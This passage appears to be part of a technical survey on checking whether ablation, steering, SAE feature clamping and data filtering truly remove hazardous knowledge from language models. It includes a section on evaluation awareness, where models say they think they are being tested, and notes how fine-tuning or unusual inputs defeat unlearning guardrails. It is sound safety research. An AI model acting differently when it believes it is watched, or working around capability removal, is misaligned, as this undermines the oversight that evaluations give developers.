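*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies both kinds of check to five models and six tasks, which range from addition to school science questions. It uses two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to estimate how much each component matters for each example, and defines a task's circuit as the components that rank in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. It then compares ablating the circuit with ablating a random set that has the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks. Matching both counts matters because an MLP block is much larger than an attention head. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are only about 4% of the components but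 up to 41% of a circuit, so an unmatched random set would be almost all heads and would probably do too little damage to be a fair comparison.

The study measures how necessary a circuit is as follows:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{random}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{circuit}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{intact}}}$$

The numerator uses the model's accuracy after the random ablation and its accuracy after the circuit's ablation. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks chosen by EAP-IG had an average necessity of 0.56, so they clearly passed the random control. Those chosen by RelP averaged only 0.11.

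To test whether a circuit was specific to its task, the researchers also ablated the circuits of the other five tasks. They repeated the experiment with mean ablation. The *specificity gap* is the drop from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other five. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

| Parts that make up the circuit | Selection method | Gap with zero | Gap with mean |
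|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Individual MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Individual MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

With EAP-IG, ablating the components selected for another task did almost as much damage as ablating those selected for the task itself. The circuits shared many MLP blocks, which probably do general computation used in every task. Zero and mean ablation lead to the same conclusion.

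Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, but they varied from one example to the next. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit typically included about 89% of the components that mattered for a single example, but only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for it. A developer who deleted the neurons shared by a set of test questions might therefore leave intact many of the neurons that other questions on the subject depend on. The study did not test hazardous knowledge or any model with more than 4 billion parameters, so its figures may not apply in those cases, but its method does. A tester who thinks that some components carry virology knowledge should also ablate the components selected for harmless biology and check whether performance on virology questions drops just as much.

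### Activity outside the normal range

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls an activation *divergent* if an intervention has moved it outside the range that real inputs produce. An activation can be divergent even if each number in it is within its usual range. Suppose a component's activations are pairs of numbers, and real inputs only produce pairs within a distance of 1 from zero. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from zero. The researchers found divergence with all three common intervention methods they tested.

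Divergence is harmless for many purposes if the later layers ignore it. It is harmful if it activates a *hidden pathway*, which is a part of the network that stays inactive on real inputs of that kind but affects the answer after the intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Its activation consists of four numbers $(a,b,c,d)$, which feed three units:

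$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\; b - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\; a + b - c - d)$$

The network answers A if the three units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Only the first four rows of the table are real inputs.

| Input | Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
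| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first case, plus (2, 0, 5, −3) | (2, 0, 6, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first case, plus (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |

In the fifth row, the activation is far outside the normal range, but the change cancels out in all three units, so it is harmless. The sixth row adds the average difference between the A and B activations, a common way to turn one class into the other. The answer changes to A as intended, but only because of $u_3$, which is zero for every real input. A researcher who looked only at the answer would believe this intervention showed how the network recognises A.

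The harmless change in this example is about seven times as large as the harmful one, so size is a poor guide to whether a change is harmful. Whether a change is harmful also depends on the claim. The sixth row supports the claim that someone can make the network answer A, but not a claim about how it normally does so. Grant and colleagues add that an intervention may seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another, which is a reason to repeat it with varied prompts.

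### Detecting hidden pathways

Nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real language model work through hidden pathways, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit stayed inactive unless its input exceeded the highest value any test prompt produced, so the models answered the prompts as before. They then intervened to change the answer from "is" to "are", or from "he" to "she". They repeated each intervention with the planted units switched off to learn which successes had depended on those units.

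They used these cases to score several detectors. The score is the probability that a detector finds a success through a planted pathway more suspicious than a genuine success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One detector measured how far the changed activation was from the nearest normal one. Another, *Hidden-Pathway Contribution* (HPC), examines the later layers. It records each later neuron's range on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, then repeats the intervention while holding every neuron within its range:

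$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\; M - M_{\text{held}})}{M_{\text{typical}}}$$

$M$ is the model's margin for its answer after the intervention, $M_{\text{held}}$ is the margin for that answer with the neurons held in range, and $M_{\text{typical}}$ is the median margin on ordinary prompts. A high score means the answer depended on abnormal activity. A variant first moves each layer's whole pattern of activity closer to patterns that occur naturally. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across models and tasks.

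| Detector | Pathway pushes single neurons out of range | Every neuron stays in range, but the combination is abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest normal activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with whole patterns corrected | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from normal activations was often worse than guessing, because successes through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted units allowed small changes to tip the decision. HPC worked well when single neurons left their normal range, but that is the condition it tests for. No detector was reliable when only the combination of neuron activations was abnormal.

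Interventions found by optimisation seem especially likely to use hidden pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, Liu and Chen used optimisation to search for a direction in the activations that would switch the answer. When the planted pathways pushed single neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the successful switches depended on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising abnormal activity in later layers during the search reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%. These results give some support to the concern that a fitted ablation constant could make a network perform a task in a new way, although Liu and Chen did not test fitted constants.

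Researchers disagree about how common hidden pathways are in unaltered models. Liu and Chen recount that Makelov and colleagues built a case in which replacing part of an activation worked through a normally dormant pathway, and that Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice. Liu and Chen's own results mostly support Wu and colleagues for standard interventions. In the unaltered models, at most 0.8% of any standard intervention's successes relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range.

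Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When the researchers kept the search from using the direction it would normally have found and the one or four directions in which activations vary most, about 30% of its successes on "is" or "are" relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen treat these as candidates because they cannot confirm the mechanism without planted units.

The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways that put neurons out of range. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80% to 94% of those cases, but at most 2.6% of the cases where only the combination of neuron values was abnormal. Liu and Chen also did not test zero ablation, which Rushing and Nanda found changes the overall size of the activations more than mean or resample ablation does.

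A tester could adapt HPC to an ablation by repeating the ablation while holding the later neurons within their normal ranges. If most of the lost score returns, the damage probably came from abnormal activity rather than from losing the component's information. If it doesn't return, abnormal combinations of in-range activations could still be the cause. Holding neurons in range can also trigger self-repair, so the result is an estimate.

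| Symptom | Likely error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating a component hardly lowers the score | Treating it as unimportant when a backup or a counterweight hides its role | Ablate it together with likely backups, and compare the drop with the sum of the separate drops |
| Removing a feature does not change the behaviour | Overlooking related features or other words that carry the same information | Remove related features at every position |
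| The score falls, but random sets lower it by a similar amount | Mistaking a general loss of capacity for the loss of a capability | Ablate many random sets with the same number and types of component |
| The score falls far more than with random sets, but other subjects suffer too | Treating a component that many tasks need as specific to one | Test unrelated tasks, and ablate the components selected for those tasks |
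| Scores fall only on tests in one format | Mistaking a problem with the format for lost knowledge | Test harmless questions in that format and hazardous questions in another |
| An intervention produces the expected answer, but later neurons leave their normal range | Treating a hidden pathway as the model's usual mechanism | Repeat the intervention with those neurons held in range |
| The effect of an intervention changes with the context | Generalising from prompts in which a side effect stays hidden | Repeat the intervention with varied prompts |

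## Removing a capability by steering: where the neutral point lies

An ablation usually replaces a component's entire output, while steering changes activations only along one or a few directions. Researchers often find a direction by taking the average activation on texts that involve a concept and subtracting the average on texts that don't. To remove the concept, a tester has to decide which point along the direction counts as the concept being absent, and move the activations to that point.

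### Three operations and what each assumes

Let $v$ be an activation and $r$ a direction. The amount of $r$ in $v$ is

$$\alpha = \frac{r \cdot v}{\|r\|^2}$$

Testers commonly change this amount in one of three ways:

- *Adding a vector* gives $v + c\,r$, where a negative strength $c$ weakens the concept. Every text gets the same push, so the result depends on where the activation started.
- *Projecting the direction out* gives $v - \alpha r$, which sets the amount to zero. This assumes that zero means absence.
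- *Fixing the direction at a value* gives $v - \alpha r + k\,r$, so every text ends at the same amount $k$. This assumes that the tester knows which $k$ means absence.

With a sparse autoencoder, the tester usually fixes the activation of a feature, which has its own direction $d$. Changing the feature's activation from $f$ to $k$ changes the model's activation by $(k - f)\,d$, so fixing the feature at a large negative value adds a large vector whenever the tester applies it.

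Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that zero is not a natural starting point. Most behaviours are present to some degree in ordinary text, and typical activations are often far from zero. They measure from a reference point $v_0$ instead, the average of activations without the concept:

$$v' = v - \alpha r + \alpha_0 r, \qquad \alpha_0 = \frac{r \cdot v_0}{\|r\|^2}$$

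The neutral point along the direction is $\alpha_0$, the average component of activations without the concept. Projecting out the direction sets an activation's component to zero, so it reaches the neutral point only if $\alpha_0 = 0$.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and only the first depends on whether the text is about virology. The average is (4, 1) on other subjects and (10, 1) on virology, so $r$ is (6, 0). The table shows what happens to a virology question and a history question.

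| Operation | Virology question | History question |
|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 3) | (4, 2) |
| Subtract $r$ | (4, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Project $r$ out | (0, 3) | (0, 2) |
| Fix at the average for other subjects | (4, 3) | (4, 2) |

Subtracting $r$ gives the virology question a value that would be normal for another subject, but pushes the history question well below normal. Projecting out $r$ moves both to 0, which is as abnormal for history as for virology. Only the last operation gives the virology question a normal value for another subject without changing the history question.

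Projecting out the direction can also change the activation too little. If the component averaged −4 on other subjects and 2 on virology, setting it to zero would still leave it two thirds of the way from the other-subjects average to the virology average. A tester might see the capability survive and wrongly conclude that it does not depend on this direction.

Even moving the activation to the correct neutral point may not make the model ignorant of virology. A direction found by comparing virology texts with other texts represents the subject of a text, and a model that never learned virology can still recognise a question about viruses. Steering to the neutral point may instead make the model treat the question as if it were about something else.

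### A biology feature fixed at zero

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, by Farrell, Lau and Conmy, describes an early attempt to remove hazardous knowledge by steering. To test only questions whose answers the model knew, they kept those that gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. The model answered 560 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions correctly in the usual order, but only 172 in all 24. A model that picks letters at random has practically no chance of getting a question right in every order, though one that picks options by their wording could.

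They then chose a single feature, which responded to text about evolution, mutation and adaptation. Its highest activation was 10.88 on a sample of WMDP text and 2.6 on an equally large sample of web text. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the feature was active mainly on the correct option.

Fixing the feature at 0 made no noticeable difference, and the model still gave the correct option a probability above 0.99. Values down to −5 changed very little. Between −10 and −15, probability shifted from the correct option to one of the wrong ones, and at about −20 the wrong option's probability rose above 0.99. The model's scores on unrelated examination questions fell only when the value went below −30. Farrell and colleagues concluded that zero is ineffective and that negative values are necessary.

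The formula for the neutral point suggests another interpretation. The autoencoder is designed to keep most features at zero on most text, so this feature's average on other subjects was probably close to zero. If so, zero was roughly the right neutral point, and the experiment shows that the model could answer this question without the feature. Other features may have carried the same information. A tester could then correctly conclude that fixing the feature at zero had not removed the knowledge.

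At −20, the feature was nearly twice as far below zero as its highest recorded activation was above zero. An autoencoder of this kind never produces negative activations, so the later layers received a signal unlike any they receive in normal use. The wrong answer shows that this signal can change the model's choice, but it is poor evidence that the model lost any knowledge.

### Confident errors and guesses

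A model that has only lost a fact should be uncertain of the answer, but the steered model was almost certain of a wrong one. This may be because the feature was active mainly on the correct option, so that a strongly negative value counted as evidence against it. The model would then reject that option because of its evolutionary language while still storing the relevant biology.

Asking the question in all 24 orders helps distinguish these cases. The table shows how many correct answers to expect from different kinds of model.

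| How the model chooses | Correct answers out of 24 |
|---|---|
| It knows the answer | 24 |
| It guesses afresh each time | 6 on average, usually between 4 and 8 |
| It always picks the same letter | Exactly 6 |
| It always picks the same wrong option | 0 |
| It picks an option by its wording, such as the longest | 24 if that option is correct, otherwise 0 |

Steering made the model answer the bat question wrongly in 19 of the 24 orders, leaving it correct in 5. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a perfectly unlearned model should be correct in at most 6, so the steering succeeded by that standard. But this count doesn't show that the model was guessing, because a model that confidently rejects the correct option in most orders can also score 5. The tester should record which option the model chose in each order and the probability it assigned to that option.

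The limit of 6 also works better for an average over many questions than for a single question, because a model that guesses anew in each order would exceed it on about 39% of questions. For other combinations of features and questions, steering produced wrong answers in anywhere from 2 to all 24 of the orders, so results on one question don't reliably predict results on another.

An intervention might destroy the knowledge and leave the model guessing, or replace it with a consistent wrong belief. The researchers were unsure which would be easier or more desirable. The difference matters for a claim that a capability is gone, because consistently avoiding the right option can itself reveal the answer.

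### Later feature clamping

*Clamping* a feature means fixing it at a chosen value. Farrell and colleagues also clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once in the newer gemma-2-2b-it. This removed about as many correct answers as RMU, the fine-tuning method that scrambles activations, but harmed performance on other subjects as much or more.

Later studies reduced that damage mainly by changing when the clamp acts. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, clamp the chosen features only if the share of a text that activates any of them is unusually high compared with ordinary text. They tested gemma-2-2b-it on the 522 biology questions it had answered correctly in every order of the answer choices, and chose settings that kept at least 99% of its score on selected general examination questions. Accuracy on the biology questions fell to 29.64%, compared with 50.00%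 for RMU and 59.22% for Farrell and colleagues' method.

Muhamed and colleagues justify their choice of features partly with a proof, under simplifying assumptions, about how much the output would change if each feature were set to zero. But in their experiments they clamped the features far below zero, at values between −10 and −500, where the proof does not apply.

The experiments by Khoriaty and colleagues raise further doubt about whether these clamps remove biology knowledge. Their most effective version used biology features only to detect the subject. When any of them was active enough, the system set a different feature, which an automated labelling tool had associated with refusing requests, to −500. Accuracy fell from 58.6% to 27.2% on the biology questions and from 57.1% to 53.5% on a selection of general examination questions. Clamping the biology features themselves at −300 lowered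 the biology score slightly less, to 29.9%. Apparently, detecting biology and then disturbing the model strongly enough can produce a near-chance score without acting on the biology features.

Other researchers have returned to zero. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, first taught four models facts about fictitious authors. For each author, they found the features that were more active on that author than on the others, and multiplied them by factors from 1 down to about 0.02. They compared the resulting increases in loss:

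$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\text{forget}} + \epsilon}{\Delta_{\text{retain}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{forget}}$ is the increase on questions about the chosen author, $\Delta_{\text{retain}}$ is the increase on questions about the others, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In Llama-3.2-1B, $S$ averaged 3.08 with an autoencoder of about 4,000 features and 6.06 with one of about 64,000. In the smallest GPT-2 model, $S$ fell slightly, from 2.34 to 2.03.

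Scaling features towards zero can therefore be selective, at least when a tester changes 50 to 500 features instead of one. But $S$ does not measure how much the model forgot, since loss increases of 0.06 and 0.01 give a ratio of about 6, and so do increases of 6 and 1. To judge that, a tester would also need to know the loss of a model that had never seen the author. It also helps to compare against the model running through the unaltered autoencoder, because autoencoders reproduce activations imperfectly, which can raise the loss without any steering.

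### Random directions and other controls

Steering, like ablation, needs a random control. The tester steers equally hard in random directions, at the same layer and positions in the text, and subtracts the average effect from the effect of steering in the chosen direction.

In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B worked mathematics examples in English, then a question in another language, and steered the activations towards that language. Average accuracy rose from 61.01% to 65.87%. Random vectors of the same length raised it to 62.43%, so 1.42 of the 4.86 points did not depend on having the right direction. Without this control, a tester would have overstated the effect of the language direction by about 40%.

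Farrell and colleagues ran a similar control in both of their models. When a biology feature became active, they clamped a randomly chosen feature instead. In gemma-2-2b-it, this removed far fewer correct answers and did more damage to ordinary text than clamping the biology features, so the original directions mattered. In gemma-2b-it, the random features worked about as well as the biology ones. The bat experiment used gemma-2b-it, so this result is another reason to doubt that the clamp had removed specific knowledge. The researchers had also tried other features that were active on the bat question. Some had no effect, and others changed the answer only with large side effects.

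Random directions are a weak control if the model responds to many meaningful directions. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave two models prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers, then steered the models towards the correct task. On their scale, an effect of 1 equals the improvement from replacing the activation at the end of the prompt, from the chosen layer onwards, with the activation from a correct prompt.

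For translation into Spanish in Llama, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.82, and none of four other vectors of the same length exceeded 0.09. For putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.54. A random vector had an effect of only 0.18, but three meaningful alternatives, one of them from another task, had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. A tester who tried only the random vector would have thought Qwen's response was much more specific than it was.

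*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. If the concept is Paris and the control is Tokyo, steering with the Paris direction must make words about Paris more probable relative to words about Tokyo. Steering with the Tokyo direction must do the opposite, and random directions must do neither. Testers should choose directions and settings on one set of examples and report results on another. They should also standardise the steering strength, because the same multiplier can be weak in one model and very strong in another.

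Separate examples are especially important when a tester searches many combinations of layer and strength. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes such a search on Zephyr-7B. After the search, steering lowered the cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47% and the MMLU score only from 58.90% to 58.05%. If a tester picks the combination with the lowest score and reports that same score, some of the apparent forgetting will be due to luck.

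A test should cover a range of steering strengths as well as a range of directions. If scores on hazardous tasks fall at much lower strengths than scores on unrelated tasks, the effect is at least partly specific. If they fall together, the steering is probably damaging the model as a whole.

If a detector controls the steering and never responds to history questions, the model answers them without any steering, so a perfect history score shows only that the detector is accurate. When Muhamed and colleagues applied the clamp to every text where a chosen feature was active, strengths above 100 lowered the general examination score too. To measure the effect of the steering itself, a tester should therefore force it on for unrelated questions. Harmless questions on a neighbouring subject are also useful, because they are the most likely to trigger the detector by mistake.

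### Scores with no room to fall

Steering cannot visibly reduce a capability that is already almost absent. This *floor effect* can make a direction look irrelevant when the test could not have shown its importance.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied whether models say they think they are being tested. Another model scored each response from 0 (no sign of this belief) to 3 (behaviour changed because of it). Without steering, the four models in the main experiment averaged between 0.03 and 0.07. For Qwen3-8B, only 27 of 1,000 responses scored above 0.

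Steering towards awareness of being tested raised the average by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Olmo3-7B. Steering the other way did not consistently lower it. Heidari and colleagues point out that this is expected because the averages started so low that even complete success could lower them by only 0.03 and 0.07. The increases show that the direction can make a model talk about being tested, but the lack of a consistent decrease is not good evidence that the direction is useless for suppressing such talk.

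If an unlearned model scores 27% and an ignorant one would score 26%, steering can lower the score by only 1 point before it reaches the floor, so a small drop is almost no evidence of what the steering direction does. The tester should first check the direction on the original model, or on questions that the unlearned model still answers reliably, and report how far the score could have fallen.

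Very strong steering can cause the opposite error. Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and strength, and the researchers excluded these from the averages. An empty response contains no mention of a test, so counting it as 0 would have made the steering look successful.

### Steering within the natural range

Much of the difficulty comes from pushing activations to values that ordinary text never produces. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tried to avoid this by following the activations that a model normally produces. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages formed a loop, with the days in order.

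A straight line between two days cuts across the middle of the loop. When the researchers moved the activation along such a line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more probable than any single day. When they followed the loop instead, the answer moved smoothly from one day to the next.

This complicates the rule that the neutral point is an average. The average of all seven days lies inside the loop, where the model's activations do not normally occur. The average activation on harmless subjects could also differ from the activation on any one of them, so a tester should check whether real activations occur near the chosen point. Keeping the steered activations within their natural range is also harder for hazardous knowledge than for weekdays, because there is no obvious path from knowing virology to not knowing it.

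Staying within the natural range can make steering too weak to measure. The vectors that worked for Shih and colleagues were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between a prompt with correct examples and one with wrong examples. When they shortened the vectors to that natural length, the effects fell to 0.007 and 0.017. Replacing the activation at the steered layer with the one from the correct prompt also had almost no effect.

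The two studies' results may differ because they intervened at different places in the network. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced activations near the end, where the network has probably already computed the answer. Shih and colleagues intervened much earlier and only at the last position, so later layers could still use the unchanged activations at other positions. A tester who moves an activation to its neutral point and sees no change should therefore repeat the test at other layers and positions before concluding that the direction is irrelevant.

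Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that did what it appeared to do. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed part of the internal representation of one state without changing the written text. In the main model, the next state followed from the edited state in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for control edits, so the model was computing with the new value.

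A stronger test of whether steering has removed a fact is to ask questions that depend on the fact without stating it. If the steered model answers the original question wrongly but still uses the fact correctly elsewhere, the steering has changed an answer but left the knowledge available.

### Claims about the steered system

Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it can support a claim about the outputs of the model and steering system together, but not a claim that the weights have lost information. Hatua and colleagues therefore warn against presenting their method as certified deletion.

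For a company that keeps its weights private, a claim about the system may be enough, but it depends on the detector as well as the clamp. Li and colleagues, whose system replies "I don't know" when its detector responds, prove a limit on how much forbidden knowledge can leak:

$$\text{average leakage} \le \epsilon_f\, L_{\max}$$

Here $\epsilon_f$ is the share of forbidden cases that the detector misses, and $L_{\max}$ is the most that any one case can leak. The proof holds only if the replacement reply leaks nothing and the cases are like those used to measure $\epsilon_f$, but someone trying to get around the system will look for different cases. If customers can fine-tune the model, the tester has to include fine-tuning in the test. Muhamed and colleagues found that their guardrail gradually lost its effect as they fine-tuned the underlying model on the hazardous questions.

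In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) accept that steering leaves the knowledge intact, and they move the suppression into the weights. They fine-tune a model so that chosen features become less active on hazardous text, while keeping its activations on harmless text close to the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 68.29% to 30.93%, and accuracy on school and college biology fell from 76.81% to 74.13%. An attacker can no longer restore the old score just by switching off a steering system. However, less active features and lower scores do not show that the knowledge has been removed from the weights.

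## Comparing with a model that never had the capability

A reference model that never had the knowledge makes it easier to judge whether that knowledge has left another model's weights. A guessing rate provides only a score to compare against, while a reference model also shows how a model without the knowledge handles neighbouring subjects and how quickly it learns the missing material. But a reference model is expensive to make, and any mistake in making it affects every comparison.

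### Making a reference model

The most literal method is to train again from scratch without the forget set. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), considers this computationally infeasible for large language models. It also rejects SISA, a variant that needs less computation because the developer splits the training data into parts and saves intermediate checkpoints, so a deletion requires repeating only some of the training. Retraining is practical if the developer added the forget set during fine-tuning, because the tester can return to the earlier model and repeat only that stage.

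A developer who has not yet trained the model can train two versions, one on all the data and one on filtered data. The main expense is the second training run. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents related to biological threats, and each of their runs took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 high-end processors. A $476,000 contract covered all their pretraining runs. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

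The third method is to train two models on the same text, with extra material added for one of them. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary English web text, and the other on the same text with book passages, test questions and biographies inserted. Many of the biographies were made up from a template. The model without the insertions is the reference. This method also takes two training runs, but the *Hubble* models are public, so other testers can use them for free. Because the inserted material is harmless, testers can use these pairs to test an unlearning method but not a claim about weapons capabilities.

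In all three methods, the two models should differ only in the material under test, which requires matching several things:

- **Amount of training.** A model that simply skips the filtered documents gets less practice at everything. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered model then sees more of the other subjects, which can make it slightly better at them.
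- **Related science.** A filter for hazardous biology also removes ordinary biology. For one of their filters, O'Brien and colleagues replaced removed documents with others that contained suspicious terms but that a classifier had judged harmless.
- **Question format.** Filtering can remove exam-like text, leaving the reference unused to the test, which is why O'Brien and colleagues checked the effect of multiple-choice practice.
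- **Order.** Wei and colleagues placed each insertion between two existing documents and otherwise kept the training sequence almost unchanged.

The choice of replacement text also matters. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on biology papers that another model had rewritten to contain false information. They expected this to reduce the filtered models' knowledge further, but it often raised their scores on hazardous biology. They suspect that text resembling real biology helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

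Wei and colleagues also built a comparison into each model that received insertions. They randomly assigned texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed 7,540 web documents that matched any of these texts so that the counts would be accurate. The texts that appeared 0 times show how well the model does on similar material it never saw. A tester can compare forgotten biographies with unseen ones in the same model, so differences between two training runs don't affect the result.

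### Models trained without documents on biological threats

To build their filter, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 research papers on hazardous biology. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main training stage of 500 billion tokens, and 9.36% in a final stage of 50 billion tokens that contained more science and more examples of following instructions. The weak filter was identical in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the suspicious documents and approved some, so the filter removed only 4.96%.

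All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and the same design. The table shows their scores.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, without the most guessable questions | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| WMDP biology, answer options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general examinations) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
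| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

Filtering removed nearly all the measurable knowledge of hazardous biology with little loss of general ability. But the unfiltered model had little of that knowledge to begin with. With the answer options hidden, it scored only about 12 points above the strongly filtered model. If an unlearned model kept a sixth of that knowledge, it would score about 2 points above the filtered model, which is roughly one standard deviation of the difference between two such scores. Tests on these models can therefore show that most of the knowledge is gone, but the models are too weak for the tests to detect a small remainder.

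The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous-biology papers from the WMDP forget set, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this much better than models protected by circuit breaking, which disrupts activations on hazardous text. The researchers estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards applied after training.

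In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much training in absolute terms. Each run took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. A reference model can therefore still learn the capability, though they think good training data may be a greater obstacle than computing power, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

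It can also use information from the prompt that it did not learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. Like the unfiltered model, the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and a prompt that contained the abstract.

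"Absent" therefore means only that these models lack the facts. If a model can search the web, matching this reference is not evidence that the model cannot help with hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the added danger may be small, since a person with the same search tool could find the information directly.

The test with abstracts also helps distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that can no longer process the subject. A model that only lacks the fact should do much better when the prompt supplies it. If an unlearned model still fails, the unlearning has probably damaged its ability to process the subject, so its low score without the abstract is weak evidence that the fact is gone.

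### Filtering tokens and removing parameters

If a document about farming contains one sentence about a disease, a document filter has to keep that sentence or discard the whole document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to it. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, the filter also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model could not read them.

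The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the token-filtered model, which had medical tokens hidden during training, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. The document-filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The token-filtered models scored near the guessing rate on two medical examinations and slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

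These models could still recognise medical text. A simple classifier reading their activations distinguished medical from other tokens nearly as well as one reading the unfiltered model's, although it was worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. An unlearned model's ability to recognise a subject is therefore no evidence that it retains knowledge of the subject.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the unwanted material but confined most of what it learned from that material to removable parameters. In each layer of the model, which had 254 million parameters, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. Wikipedia articles labelled as biology could change only these reserved parameters. While training on some of the articles labelled as harmless, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero,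 so the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network normally. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero permanently, which is a sensible replacement value because the network had already been trained with it.

Both studies measured how much fine-tuning each model needed to predict the removed subject as well as an unfiltered model does. For comparison, they included RMU, which scrambles activations after training. The table gives each amount relative to RMU's in the same study.

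| Method | Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters | Biology, 254 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 1 |
| Filtering documents on the subject | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Filtering documents on related sciences too | Not tested | 7 |
| Filtering tokens, still visible to the model | 3 | Not tested |
| Filtering tokens, hidden from the model | 13 | Not tested |
| Removable parameters | Not tested | 7 |

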